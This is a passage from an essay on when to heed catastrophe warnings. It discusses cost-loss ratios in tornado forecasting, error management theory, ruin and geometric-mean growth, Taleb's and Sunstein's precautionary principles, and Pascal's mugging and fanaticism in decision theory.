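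The row for *L*/*C* = 2 reproduces the score that Finley's critics used against him. Even a perfect forecaster would have spent 51 units on protection against the 51 tornadoes. Subtracting those units from each total leaves 51 for never warning and 95 for Finley, which are their numbers of errors. Counting errors therefore ranks the two correctly for people whose avoidable loss is twice the cost of taking cover, but incorrectly for anyone with much more at stake.

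The forecasts were most valuable when *L* was about 55 times *C*, because someone who knew only how common tornadoes were would then have expected about the same loss from never taking cover as from always taking it. Compared with either policy, following Finley's forecasts saved 52% of what perfect forecasts would have saved. Peirce's score for the forecasts is also 52%, and Richardson explains that this score gives the greatest value a set of yes-or-no forecasts can have for any user.

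The ratios describe whole districts, so a single household should not rely on them. Finley divided the central and eastern United States into eighteen districts, and most of his forecasts covered eight hours, so even a correct warning sent many people to shelter who were nowhere near the tornado. Curtis, a later critic, suggested drawing a new area around the danger each day. Finley also thought his reports, from just over 800 stations, were too few to cover the area, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody reported.

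In 1890 another participant, Nichols, came close to stating the general rule. He thought a probability too low for an ordinary weather forecast might justify a warning of tornadoes or destructive gales, and wrote that "the greater the importance the smaller need be the probability involved". He also wanted forecasters to say how uncertain they were, to protect public confidence in their forecasts.

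### Smoke detectors and snakes

Manufacturers make smoke alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off. They accept many harmless false alarms to reduce the risk that an alarm stays silent during a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that natural selection has set the body's defences in the same way. Anxiety, coughing, vomiting and pain do little harm compared with what can happen if they fail to appear when needed, so a healthy body will often produce them unnecessarily.

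Nesse's example is an animal that hears a noise and may need to flee from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and being attacked does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run if the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be false alarms, but that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. A loud roar is much more likely to come from a lion, so the share of false alarms across all flights will be lower. Even so, the animal may be behaving correctly if most of its flights are false alarms.

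Nesse recalls on his website that he could not at first believe his calculations. He also calls the principle a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet because there is so much to gain. Critics of that wager object to letting very large stakes settle a decision.

In his medical examples, doctors can usually suppress alarms such as cough and fever safely, because the defence is often stronger than the danger requires. Occasionally the harm is severe, as when a patient develops pneumonia because doctors suppressed their cough too much after surgery. A doctor who had suppressed coughs in only a few patients might reasonably think that coughing served no purpose.

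The standard calculation also treats each alarm as a separate decision. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a paper on animals that respond to other species' warnings, starts with that assumption, then relaxes it to account for dwindling energy reserves. An animal that flees too often may lack the energy for its next escape. People who heed one warning after another may also find each response harder to bear than the last.

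Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, apply this reasoning to beliefs. They propose that if one error was repeatedly more harmful than the other during human evolution, natural selection would have biased people's judgement towards the less harmful error, even if this made them wrong more often. Their main application is courtship. They argue that ancestral men lost more by overlooking a woman's sexual interest than by imagining it, and that ancestral women lost more by trusting a man who would leave them than by doubting one who would stay.

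In Haselton and Buss's first study, 217 undergraduates rated statements on a seven-point scale. Women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on average, while men rated it at 3.96. Haselton and Buss had predicted this difference and replicated it in a second study of 289 people. But both figures are opinions, and the men may have been too generous to their own sex. Men also saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at a party, whether a man or a woman was smiling. The older theory that men read sexual meaning into everything explains this about as well as a bias for detecting interested women does.

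Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist*, derive the theory from the criterion formula. They imagine a place where sticks are nine times as common as snakes and jumping away from a stick costs 1 unit. If failing to notice a snake costs 50, β is about 0.18. The animal should then jump even when a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. Since sticks are also nine times as common, the odds against a snake in that case are about 50 to 1. An animal that jumps at those odds will nearly always be wrong but is still better off.

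Human hearing shows a similar pattern. In experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff, listeners judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were getting quieter. Someone who expects an approaching object too early wastes a little time, while someone who expects it too late may be hit.

*The evolution of error*, by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, lists seventeen works that use this reasoning, from Pascal in 1669 to studies of animal signals, immune defences and overconfidence. Few of the later works cite each other. One, on international relations, proposes that states do better to overestimate a rival's aggression than to be caught unprepared. In another, *False alarm over environmental false alarms* (2003), Stephen Pacala and others argue that scientists raise too few environmental alarms, given how much more inaction costs than action.

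So many independent discoveries are good evidence that the reasoning is sound. They are weaker evidence that any particular alarm is set correctly, because that depends on the losses from each kind of error. Several of the seventeen works contain no measurements, only an argument that one error must have been worse than the other. Johnson and colleagues also warn that biases suited to ancestral dangers may do harm under modern conditions. A defender of dismissal can use this point to argue that if people have inherited a tendency to panic, a habit of doubting alarms might correct it. But the defender would still have to compare today's losses to know how much correction people need, and blanket dismissal applies the same correction to a rumour about shampoo as to one about a reactor.

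### Heeding a warning that is probably false

McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that what people do should not be confused with what they believe. People can guard against a danger without believing that it is there. Error management theory can obscure this by making caution look like a false belief that helps people survive. Haselton and Nettle encourage the confusion by defining belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", which implies that everyone who buys fire insurance believes their house will burn down.

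McKay and Efferson illustrate the difference with the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose that a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman with at least a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. His estimate of his own appeal is accurate, even though an observer might think him vain.

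How likely a warning must be to justify acting on it depends on the harm each error would cause. If dismissing a true warning is as harmful as acting on a false one, a person who minimizes expected loss acts when the warning has more than a 50% chance of being true. If dismissing a true warning is nine times as harmful, she acts above 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as harmful, above 1%. Most of this drop happens at the lower ratios, so even a modest difference in harm can justify acting on a warning that is probably false.

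This makes it hard to infer people's beliefs from their precautions. In McKay and Efferson's model, someone may become more cautious because she thinks the danger more likely, because she thinks a miss would be worse, or because she has become more confident that the two errors are not equally bad. A neighbour who stores a month's food may expect a disaster, or may think one very unlikely but store the food because it is cheap. Efferson, McKay and Fehr's *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* includes present incentives, biases that evolved under ancestral incentives, and social learning among the possible explanations for harmful choices. Someone responding to present incentives may have no false beliefs.

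McKay and Efferson accept that a distorted belief could be useful, but only if something prevents people from forming an accurate one. Someone in the path of a falling rock does better to know exactly when it will arrive and step aside early than to misjudge its arrival. Johnson and colleagues reply that such obstacles are common. Brains cannot keep track of every probability and potential loss, an exaggerated fear may work faster than a calculation, and natural selection can only modify what already exists. These limits may explain why people have biases, but a government or company with time to consider a warning has much less need to rely on them.

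Keeping the belief accurate and adjusting the threshold instead also has a practical advantage, because people use one belief for many decisions with different costs. If someone persuades herself that a flood is likely in order to justify buying sandbags, she may go on to sell her house. An accurate estimate of 2% would have justified the sandbags but not the sale. Richardson found the same advantage in rain forecasts. A yes-or-no forecast for five days ahead gave no benefit to users whose *C*/*L* was below 0.2 or above 0.6, while forecasts that stated a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold.

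In the worked example where a miss carries a loss of 1,000, only about one in 450 of the warnings heeded under the best rule is true. A judge who followed that rule would expect each precaution to be wasted, so a wasted precaution would not show that she was foolish to take it. She also has no need to exaggerate the danger. If she puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and it does not happen, the outcome is the one she thought most likely.

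A dismisser who tells her that the warning is probably false gives her no reason to change her mind, because she already agrees. He would have to persuade her that the chance is below her threshold, which is 0.1% for a precaution costing a thousandth of the avoidable loss, or that the precaution costs more or would prevent less than she thinks. Each of these arguments requires some knowledge of the particular danger, which he can't get from a policy of never examining warnings.

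## The case for putting survival first

The cost-loss rule relies on later savings to make up for earlier losses, which cannot happen once a loss has ruined the person using the rule. Suppose a gambler stakes everything he owns on each round of a game, with an even chance of tripling his money or losing it all. Each round multiplies his money by 1.5 on average, so after ten rounds the average is nearly 58 times what he started with. But he has anything left only if he wins all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. The average is high because it includes the rare winner, who ends up with 59,049 times his starting money, while everyone else ends up with nothing.

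People who put survival first think some catastrophe warnings present the same kind of choice, so they consider savings only after survival. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) writes that decision theory is about "getting out of trouble and ensuring survival".

### How small risks add up

With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the volcano on Alexander's island has a 0.999ⁿ chance of not erupting for *n* years. The chance of at least one eruption is therefore about 39% over 500 years and 63% over 1,000 years. To keep it below 1% for 500 years, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 50,000.

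The risk of ruin accumulates over repeated warnings as it does over years. Suppose each warning in a series has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and dismissing a true one means ruin. Someone who dismisses a single warning is 99.9% likely to be right, but someone who dismisses 1,000 has only a 37% chance of surviving. People who judge each warning separately may never notice this accumulated risk, and a policy of dismissing all such warnings commits its followers to it in advance.

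Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, arguing that any genuine risk of ruin should be treated as if it were inevitable, because someone who survives a tiny risk of ruin and keeps taking it will eventually be ruined with probability 1. That goes too far for a risk that shrinks fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the total chance of disaster stays below 1 in 500 however long people wait, and the danger from a new technology might shrink like this as engineers learn to control it. Taleb and colleagues answer that whoever accepts one small risk as reasonable has the same grounds for accepting the next. This is a good argument against taking such risks habitually, but a weaker one against a single risk that will not recur.

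Taleb and colleagues also reject the argument that a danger can be ignored because it has not struck yet. They point out that nobody thinks a day without war makes the army unnecessary. If the island's volcano were extinct, 500 quiet years would be certain, but they would still happen 61% of the time if its yearly risk were 1 in 1,000. The record therefore hardly distinguishes an extinct volcano from one with that risk. It does rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 50, which would give only about a 1 in 24,000 chance of 500 quiet years. A long record can thus limit how large a steady risk could be, but it cannot do this for a new danger. Taleb and colleagues use such a record themselves when they argue that ordinary natural variation is safe because the earth has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years.

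### A precautionary principle for ruin only

Nothing can make up for ruin, and Taleb and colleagues give other reasons for not using cost-benefit analysis on it. Harm grows faster than the share of a system destroyed. Losing all of humanity is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, because the other nine-tenths could rebuild. Also, risks are usually estimated by counting past cases, but the first case of ruin comes too late to learn from. Taleb and colleagues add that permanent destruction has an infinite cost, but this step has problems of its own.

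Under the precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues, anyone who proposes an action suspected of risking ruin must first establish with near certainty that it is safe. The principle applies only where the harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and where the risk has fat tails, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others put together. Wealth, for example, has fat tails because one person can own more than billions of others combined. Taleb and colleagues leave all other risks to ordinary risk management.

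The principle does not cover crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not cause others to die. In their view, it does not cover vaccination or small-scale nuclear power either. A nuclear accident at that scale does its damage locally, and the risks are well studied. They would apply the principle to nuclear power on a very large scale, and to genetically modified crops on any scale. Such crops can cross with wild plants and spread irreversibly, and farmers grow a single variety over huge areas, so a hidden flaw could reach the whole food supply.

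This approach sorts warnings by the kind of loss they describe before considering how likely that loss is. It allows a shopkeeper to ignore burglary warnings if his calculations are correct, but he could not treat a warning of a worldwide plague the same way. He would therefore have to read each warning to know which kind it was.

Taleb and colleagues also argue against dismissing a warning because the models behind it are unreliable. Suppose a model predicts a quantity such as global temperature, and ruin lies four standard deviations above the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 32,000. If the model is only half as precise as its makers believe, ruin is just two standard deviations away, and the chance rises to about 1 in 44. The argument works for forecasts that could be wrong in either direction, but not for warnings based on a rumour, because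 doubting a rumour lowers the estimated chance of danger.

The principle does not fit the volcano well, because Taleb and colleagues designed it to stop people from creating dangers and the volcano is a natural one. They distrust protective schemes that add something new to a complicated system, and would rather remove the source of a threat or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. The islanders cannot remove the volcano, but they could settle some families on another island so that an eruption would no longer kill everyone.

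### Lineages that multiply

Biologists meet the same problem when they ask which inherited traits last. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, traces their answer to the mathematician's advice on insurance. Bernoulli imagined a merchant in St Petersburg waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in every hundred sink on the route, so his average loss is 500 rubles. Insurance costs 800, so he should not buy it if he considers only his expected loss in rubles. Bernoulli calculated that he should buy it unless he has more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, because losing the cargo would leave a poorer merchant with little to trade with.

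Bernoulli used what is now called the geometric mean. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. It is the right average for anything that grows by multiplication, as families do. Stearns compares a family that multiplies alternately by 2 and 3 in each generation with one that multiplies alternately by 1 and 4. Both have an arithmetic mean of 2.5, but after six generations the first has 216 descendants and the second has 64. A single multiplier of zero is worse than any number of small ones, because it makes the whole product zero.

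Suppose a bold lineage multiplies by 1.02 in 99.9% of years and by 0 in the remaining 0.1%, when a disaster kills every member. Its average multiplier is 0.999 × 1.02, or about 1.019. A cautious lineage puts some of its effort into protection and multiplies by 1.01 every year. The bold lineage has the higher average, but its geometric mean is zero.

| Years | Average size of the bold lineage, as a multiple of the cautious one | Chance that the bold lineage is still alive |
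|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 90% |
| 500 | 84 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 49 million | 14% |

The bold lineage's average lead over the cautious one grows every century, even as its chance of still being alive falls towards zero. Like the gambler's average, this lead depends on a shrinking number of enormous successes, and the cautious lineage is certain to outlast the bold one eventually.

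Biologists call this kind of caution bet-hedging. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, write that its conservative form raises a lineage's geometric mean fitness while lowering its ordinary average. According to *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, annual plants in deserts leave some of their seeds dormant even in good years, which spreads their risk. They would have more offspring next season if every seed sprouted, but a drought could then kill them all.

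This can take a long time. After 500 years the bold lineage is more likely than not to have survived, and if it has, it is about 138 times the size of the cautious one. Stearns warns that when bad years are rare, risk-taking types can outcompete careful ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations. An observer during that time would see the bold lineage flourishing and might conclude, much as the queen did, that caution was a waste.

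The geometric mean is also an imperfect guide to survival. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 individuals whose growth rate varied at random between two values. Changing the two rates while holding their geometric mean at 0.95 changed the share of populations that survived 100 generations. In another simulation, a population could divide its offspring between two habitats. The first multiplied them by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the third, while the second multiplied them by 0.98 every year. Putting all offspring in the first habitat gave the highest average growth, but populations that placed some in each survived more often. The best division depended on the number of generations considered. A population kept entirely in the second habitat would also die out eventually,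 because it would shrink by 2% a year.

### Shared risks and separate risks

The bold lineage dies out because its bad year strikes all its members at once. If the same 1 in 1,000 risk struck each member separately, about 1,000 members of a lineage of a million would die without offspring each year, and the rest would multiply by 1.02. The lineage would grow by about 1.9% a year, with hardly any variation, and would soon outgrow the cautious lineage. The ordinary average is therefore the right guide when each member faces the risk separately.

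Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives a formula that covers both cases when the fluctuations are small. In the long run, selection tends to favour the type with the higher value of

μ − ρσ²/2,

where μ is the average number of offspring, σ² is its variance, and ρ is the correlation between the fortunes of two members of the same type. If all members share the same luck, ρ is 1 and the formula gives approximately the geometric mean. If their luck is independent and there are many of them, ρ is close to 0 and only the average matters. Frank therefore thinks that the slogan "natural selection maximizes geometric mean fitness" misleads about as often as it helps.

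McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculate how much worse a shared risk is than a separate one. If a catastrophe kills a fraction *p* of a lineage, each death counts −ln(1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as a death from a separate risk. This factor is about 1.5 for a catastrophe that kills 60% and about 4.7 for one that kills 99%, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The case for treating catastrophes differently is therefore modest for most disasters, even dreadful ones, and becomes overwhelming only when almost nobody survives.

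They suggest that this may be why people dread events that kill many at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gigerenzer estimated that this led to 1,595 extra deaths on the roads. McNamara and colleagues describe a model in which every member of a lineage who flies on a given day takes the same plane. If flying is ten times safer than driving, the lineage grows fastest when 90% of its members fly and 10% drive, so that one crash cannot kill them all. But a modern traveller rarely shares a plane with most of her relatives, so she should take the safer option, and dread that makes her drive instead puts her at greater risk.

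Whether a risk is shared depends on whose survival is in question. A flood can ruin a village, but a country with thousands of villages can treat such floods as separate risks and plan for the average loss, as long as the villages don't all flood at once. Even the pillow shop could be ruined by a burglary if its owner had no savings. Taleb and colleagues are concerned with the largest unit, and leave individuals to decide whether to risk their own ruin. If the unit is humanity, there is no larger group over which the losses can average out.

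The distinction also applies to the people who hear the warnings. If they all use the same rule to dismiss warnings, they all make the same mistake at the same time. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about behaviour in general. Individuals who face independent risks can each do what is best for themselves without endangering the population, but when the whole population faces the same shocks, its members must behave differently from one another if some are to survive. A society could therefore let most people ignore the volcano and still benefit from having a few who leave at every rumble, provided that leaving is easy enough for those few to keep doing it.

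### Keeping options open

Economists have a milder argument for caution, which relies on ordinary averages and applies even when nobody faces ruin. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), explains the version that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published in 1974, the same year Claude Henry published a similar result. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to log a redwood forest or preserve it. Loggers can cut down a preserved forest later, but nobody can restore a virgin forest after it is cut. If people will know more about the forest's value next year, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

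Suppose logging a forest is worth 110 today or 100 next year, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal chances. Logging now brings in 110, which is more than the 100 that a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth on average. But if the owners wait a year and find out what preservation is worth, they can keep the forest if the answer is 200 and log it for 100 if the answer is nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 150 on average, 40 more than logging now.

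Fisher later listed three conditions for an option value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect that the uncertainty will shrink with time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. A dismisser who says "let's wait and see" may be relying on the same reasoning, and he is right if clearer signs of the danger will appear while there is still time to act. If they won't, waiting gives up protection and gains nothing. Someone who dismisses every warning never looks at the signs, so waiting has no option value for him.

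Sunstein points out that precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that builds cleaner plants cannot get its money back if climate change turns out to be mild, so uncertainty is a reason to delay the spending as well as a reason to cut emissions early. He thinks the losses from climate change are large enough to justify the investment, but he bases this on a comparison of the losses on both sides, because irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to invest.

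### When every choice carries some risk

Sunstein (2003) makes a similar but more damaging objection to a strong form of precaution that demands regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* argues that this rule "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal, which warms the climate. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but leaves others to die waiting for good ones. Genetically modified food might damage the environment, but forbidding it might deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier crops.

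He thinks the rule seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice what a new technology might destroy more readily than what it might provide, and they tend to assume that nature is kind. But he doesn't object to weaker forms of precaution. He says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", and that low probability is hardly a decisive reason not to guard against a danger.

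His objection also applies to the geometric mean. If the cautious lineage has a one in a million chance of being wiped out each year, its geometric mean falls to zero, the same as the bold lineage's. A rule that forbids any chance of ruin would forbid both, though the bold lineage runs a thousand times the risk.

Taleb and colleagues call this kind of objection the paralysis fallacy and reply to Sunstein by name, saying that he fails to separate local harm from global ruin. Making that distinction removes most of the apparent paralysis. Delays in approving medicines may kill many people, but they do not threaten humanity's survival, so regulators can weigh them against the harm from unsafe drugs in the ordinary way. If only one of two options carries a risk of global ruin, the principle clearly rules that one out.

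The two sides disagree directly about genetically modified crops. Sunstein mentions golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A and might do much good in developing countries. Taleb and colleagues reply that vitamin supplements already exist, and they compare citing famine as a reason to grow the crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That comparison is fair only if the crops could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues infer this danger from how the crops spread and how little is known about their effects, but they do not describe a likely route from a field of rice to worldwide collapse. Someone who finds the inference too weak faces an ordinary choice between a possible harm to the environment and a known shortage of vitamins.

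Their reply fails when both options carry a risk of ruin. They want more precaution about climate change because climate models are uncertain, but they would also restrict very large-scale nuclear power. If a country could cut its emissions quickly only by building a great many reactors, their principle would count against both options. They accept that acting against a threat of ruin can create new risks of ruin, and they advise people to stop a dangerous activity before trying anything more elaborate. That is sensible advice if people can do without the activity, but stopping the use of fossil fuels without a replacement would be dangerous too.

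A better reply is to compare the total chance of ruin under each option, including any ruin that the precautions themselves might cause. Over 500 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to 39%, and one of 1 in a million to 0.05%, so the cautious lineage is clearly the better choice for anyone who cares about survival. But this comparison requires probability estimates, which Taleb and colleagues hoped to avoid, and a time horizon. The safest option for the next fifty years may not be the safest for the next thousand.

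Sunstein has come to agree in part with the defenders. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes paying now for the option to prevent an irreversible harm later when its size and likelihood are unknown, and taking special precautions against the worst cases when the harm could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends the second proposal on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. He also distinguishes dangers whose probabilities are known from those whose probabilities are not. He gives the risk of ruin extra weight but, unlike Taleb and colleagues, doesn't let it override all other considerations.

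The veto is hard to maintain once every option carries some risk. Suppose the cautious lineage could halve its yearly risk, from one in a million to one in two million, by cutting its growth from 1% a year to almost nothing. If survival always came first, it would have to accept this trade and every later one like it, until it had given up everything except staying alive. Most people would refuse at some point. Anyone who refuses has given a finite value, though perhaps a very large one, to a small gain in the chance of survival, and must then work out how much a given reduction in risk is worth.

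## The case against letting very large losses decide

If survival is given a finite value, the cost-loss rule applies again, and a precaution costing *C* is worth taking when the chance of disaster exceeds *C*/*L*, where *L* is the loss the disaster would cause. Someone who wants a warning heeded can then lower the threshold as far as he likes by claiming a larger *L*. Many philosophers and economists object to letting the size of a claimed disaster make up for a lack of evidence that it will happen. They don't want to defend dismissing every warning, but people who do can use their arguments.

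### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the money, which would be a good bet at those odds, but Pascal says he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

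The mugger then claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension, and gets Pascal to admit a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day of life. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it, so on average Pascal would gain 100 days for the one he gives up. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

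Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the problem two years earlier. In his version, the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim pays five dollars. This is a catastrophe warning with a cheap precaution attached. If the size of the loss decides and the mugger can name any number, the victim should pay however low his credence in the threat, as long as it is above zero.

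Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, moves the scene to a pub, where the mugger wants a pint. The mugger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it. This argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require Pascal to believe in magic.

Philosophers call the underlying thesis fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* large enough that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also gives a version for disasters, in which for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatic would therefore accept a large and certain sacrifice to remove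 a tiny risk of a bad enough disaster, and so would anyone who minimizes expected loss and thinks there is no limit to how bad things can get.

### What it takes to reject fanaticism

Wilkinson's own intuitions are against fanaticism. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of one day giving infinitely many people blissful lives, but choosing it seems mad to most people.

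But he distrusts such reactions, because people also ignore probabilities that are not tiny. In one study he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. A dismisser who feels that a danger is too unlikely to bother with may be making the same mistake.

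The main argument for fanaticism is a chain of small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and he dies that night.

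Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three defects:

- It can be *reckless*, which is nearly the same as fanatical, and approve of the whole series of swaps.
- It can be *timid*, and at some point refuse a slightly smaller chance of a prize however much bigger the prize is.
- It can break the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

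Timid people usually think that the value of good outcomes levels off towards a maximum. Suppose that for one of them, ten billion happy years is almost as good as life can get. Offered a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, she would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so added one second to the misery. Her choices might also depend on distant galaxies, because if enough people were already flourishing there, the universe would be close to its maximum value and ending poverty on Earth would hardly improve it. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, extra years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

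Reckless people can also be exploited. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes *n* flips, the prize is 2ⁿ happy lives. Each possible value of *n* adds one life to the average, so the average prize is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A reckless person therefore prefers playing the game to any result it could produce. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains how to take money from such a person. She is first given a version of the game that pays one extra life. Once she sees her result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh game. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange, even though she could have kept her result for free by declining to exchange it.

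Infinite prizes make the problem worse, because a reckless person would prefer any chance of one to any finite prize they were sure to get. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could have built a utopia but instead spend nearly everything they have looking for infinite value, even though they are almost sure it is impossible.

Even people who are fairly confident that fanaticism is false can end up with reckless preferences. Beckstead and Thomas show that this happens if they give a reckless theory even a little credence and treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, maximizing expected utility over it. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty some other way.

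This argument is unresolved. Someone who dismisses a warning can't reject expected loss simply because it gives absurd results in extreme cases, since every alternative does too. But the successful arguments for fanaticism all involve gains or losses that can grow without limit, and few real warnings involve such stakes.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. Monton's main reason is that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long run of choices, but nobody lives long enough for gambles with one-in-a-quadrillion odds to average out.

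Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of countless people, so bets that never succeed for one person may still succeed across the whole group. This argument works for separate risks but is much less convincing for extinction, which would strike everyone at once.

Where should the threshold be? Barrett (2024), in *In Defense of Moderation*, reports three proposals:

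| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below |
|---|---|
| Buffon (1777) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet (1785) | 1 in 144,768 |
| Monton (2019) | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Buffon chose his threshold because it was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which such men don't worry about. It is 200 billion times as high as Monton's. Barrett thinks any exact figure is a mistake, because "negligible" is a vague word like "heap" or "bald". One in a billion billion is clearly negligible and one in ten clearly isn't, even if nobody can say exactly where chances stop being negligible. This also lets him answer the devil, because somewhere among the 50,000 swaps the chance of success becomes negligible, though no particular swap makes it so.

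Another defender, Nicholas Smith, argues that people cannot measure probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must let them treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same leniency would apply to the new rule. If people may ignore any probability below ε, they may also ignore any below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what to count as one probability. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, points out that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet none of them should be ignored. Likewise, the chance that an epidemic starts in a particular town on a particular day is below Buffon's threshold for nearly every town and day, even if an epidemic somewhere this year is quite likely. Someone who ignored each possibility separately would ignore the epidemic. A yearly risk of 1 in 20,000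 is also below Buffon's threshold, but over 500 years it comes to about 2.5%. Blanket dismissal covers every warning a person will ever hear, so the threshold should be compared with the chance that at least one of them is true.

One repair is to add together the chances of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, and ignore them only if the total is below the threshold. Barrett points out that if other causes already create a 1% chance of the same disaster, the total is well above the threshold, so the rule gives full weight to a precaution that lowers it by one in a billion billion. He prefers to ignore tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference, whatever the background risk.

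Barrett's version has trouble with ordinary safety work, most of which makes only a small difference. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when engineers use several layers of safeguards, each contribution does very little to prevent a disaster, yet people admire thorough engineers and inspectors. If an inspector's extra check lowers the chance of a crash by one in a million, Buffon and Condorcet would let her skip it. If her colleagues skipped theirs for the same reason, a plane would eventually crash.

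### When bigger claims are harder to believe

Pascal gave a better reply at the start of the dialogue, when he said he found the larger promise less credible. If a listener's credence falls faster than the claimed loss grows, bigger claims deserve less weight. For example, if her credence in a claimed loss of *L* is 1/*L*^1.5, the expected loss is 1/*L*^0.5, which shrinks as *L* grows.

| Claimed loss (*L*) | Credence | Expected loss |
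|---|---|---|
| 10³ | about 1 in 32,000 | 0.032 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |
| 10⁹ | about 1 in 32 trillion | 0.000032 |

Each time the mugger multiplies his claim by a thousand, the expected loss falls by a factor of about 32, so exaggerating works against him. This result depends on the exponent. If credence were 1/*L*, the expected loss would be the same for every claim. If it were 1/*L*^0.5, the largest claim in the table would have a thousand times the expected loss of the smallest.

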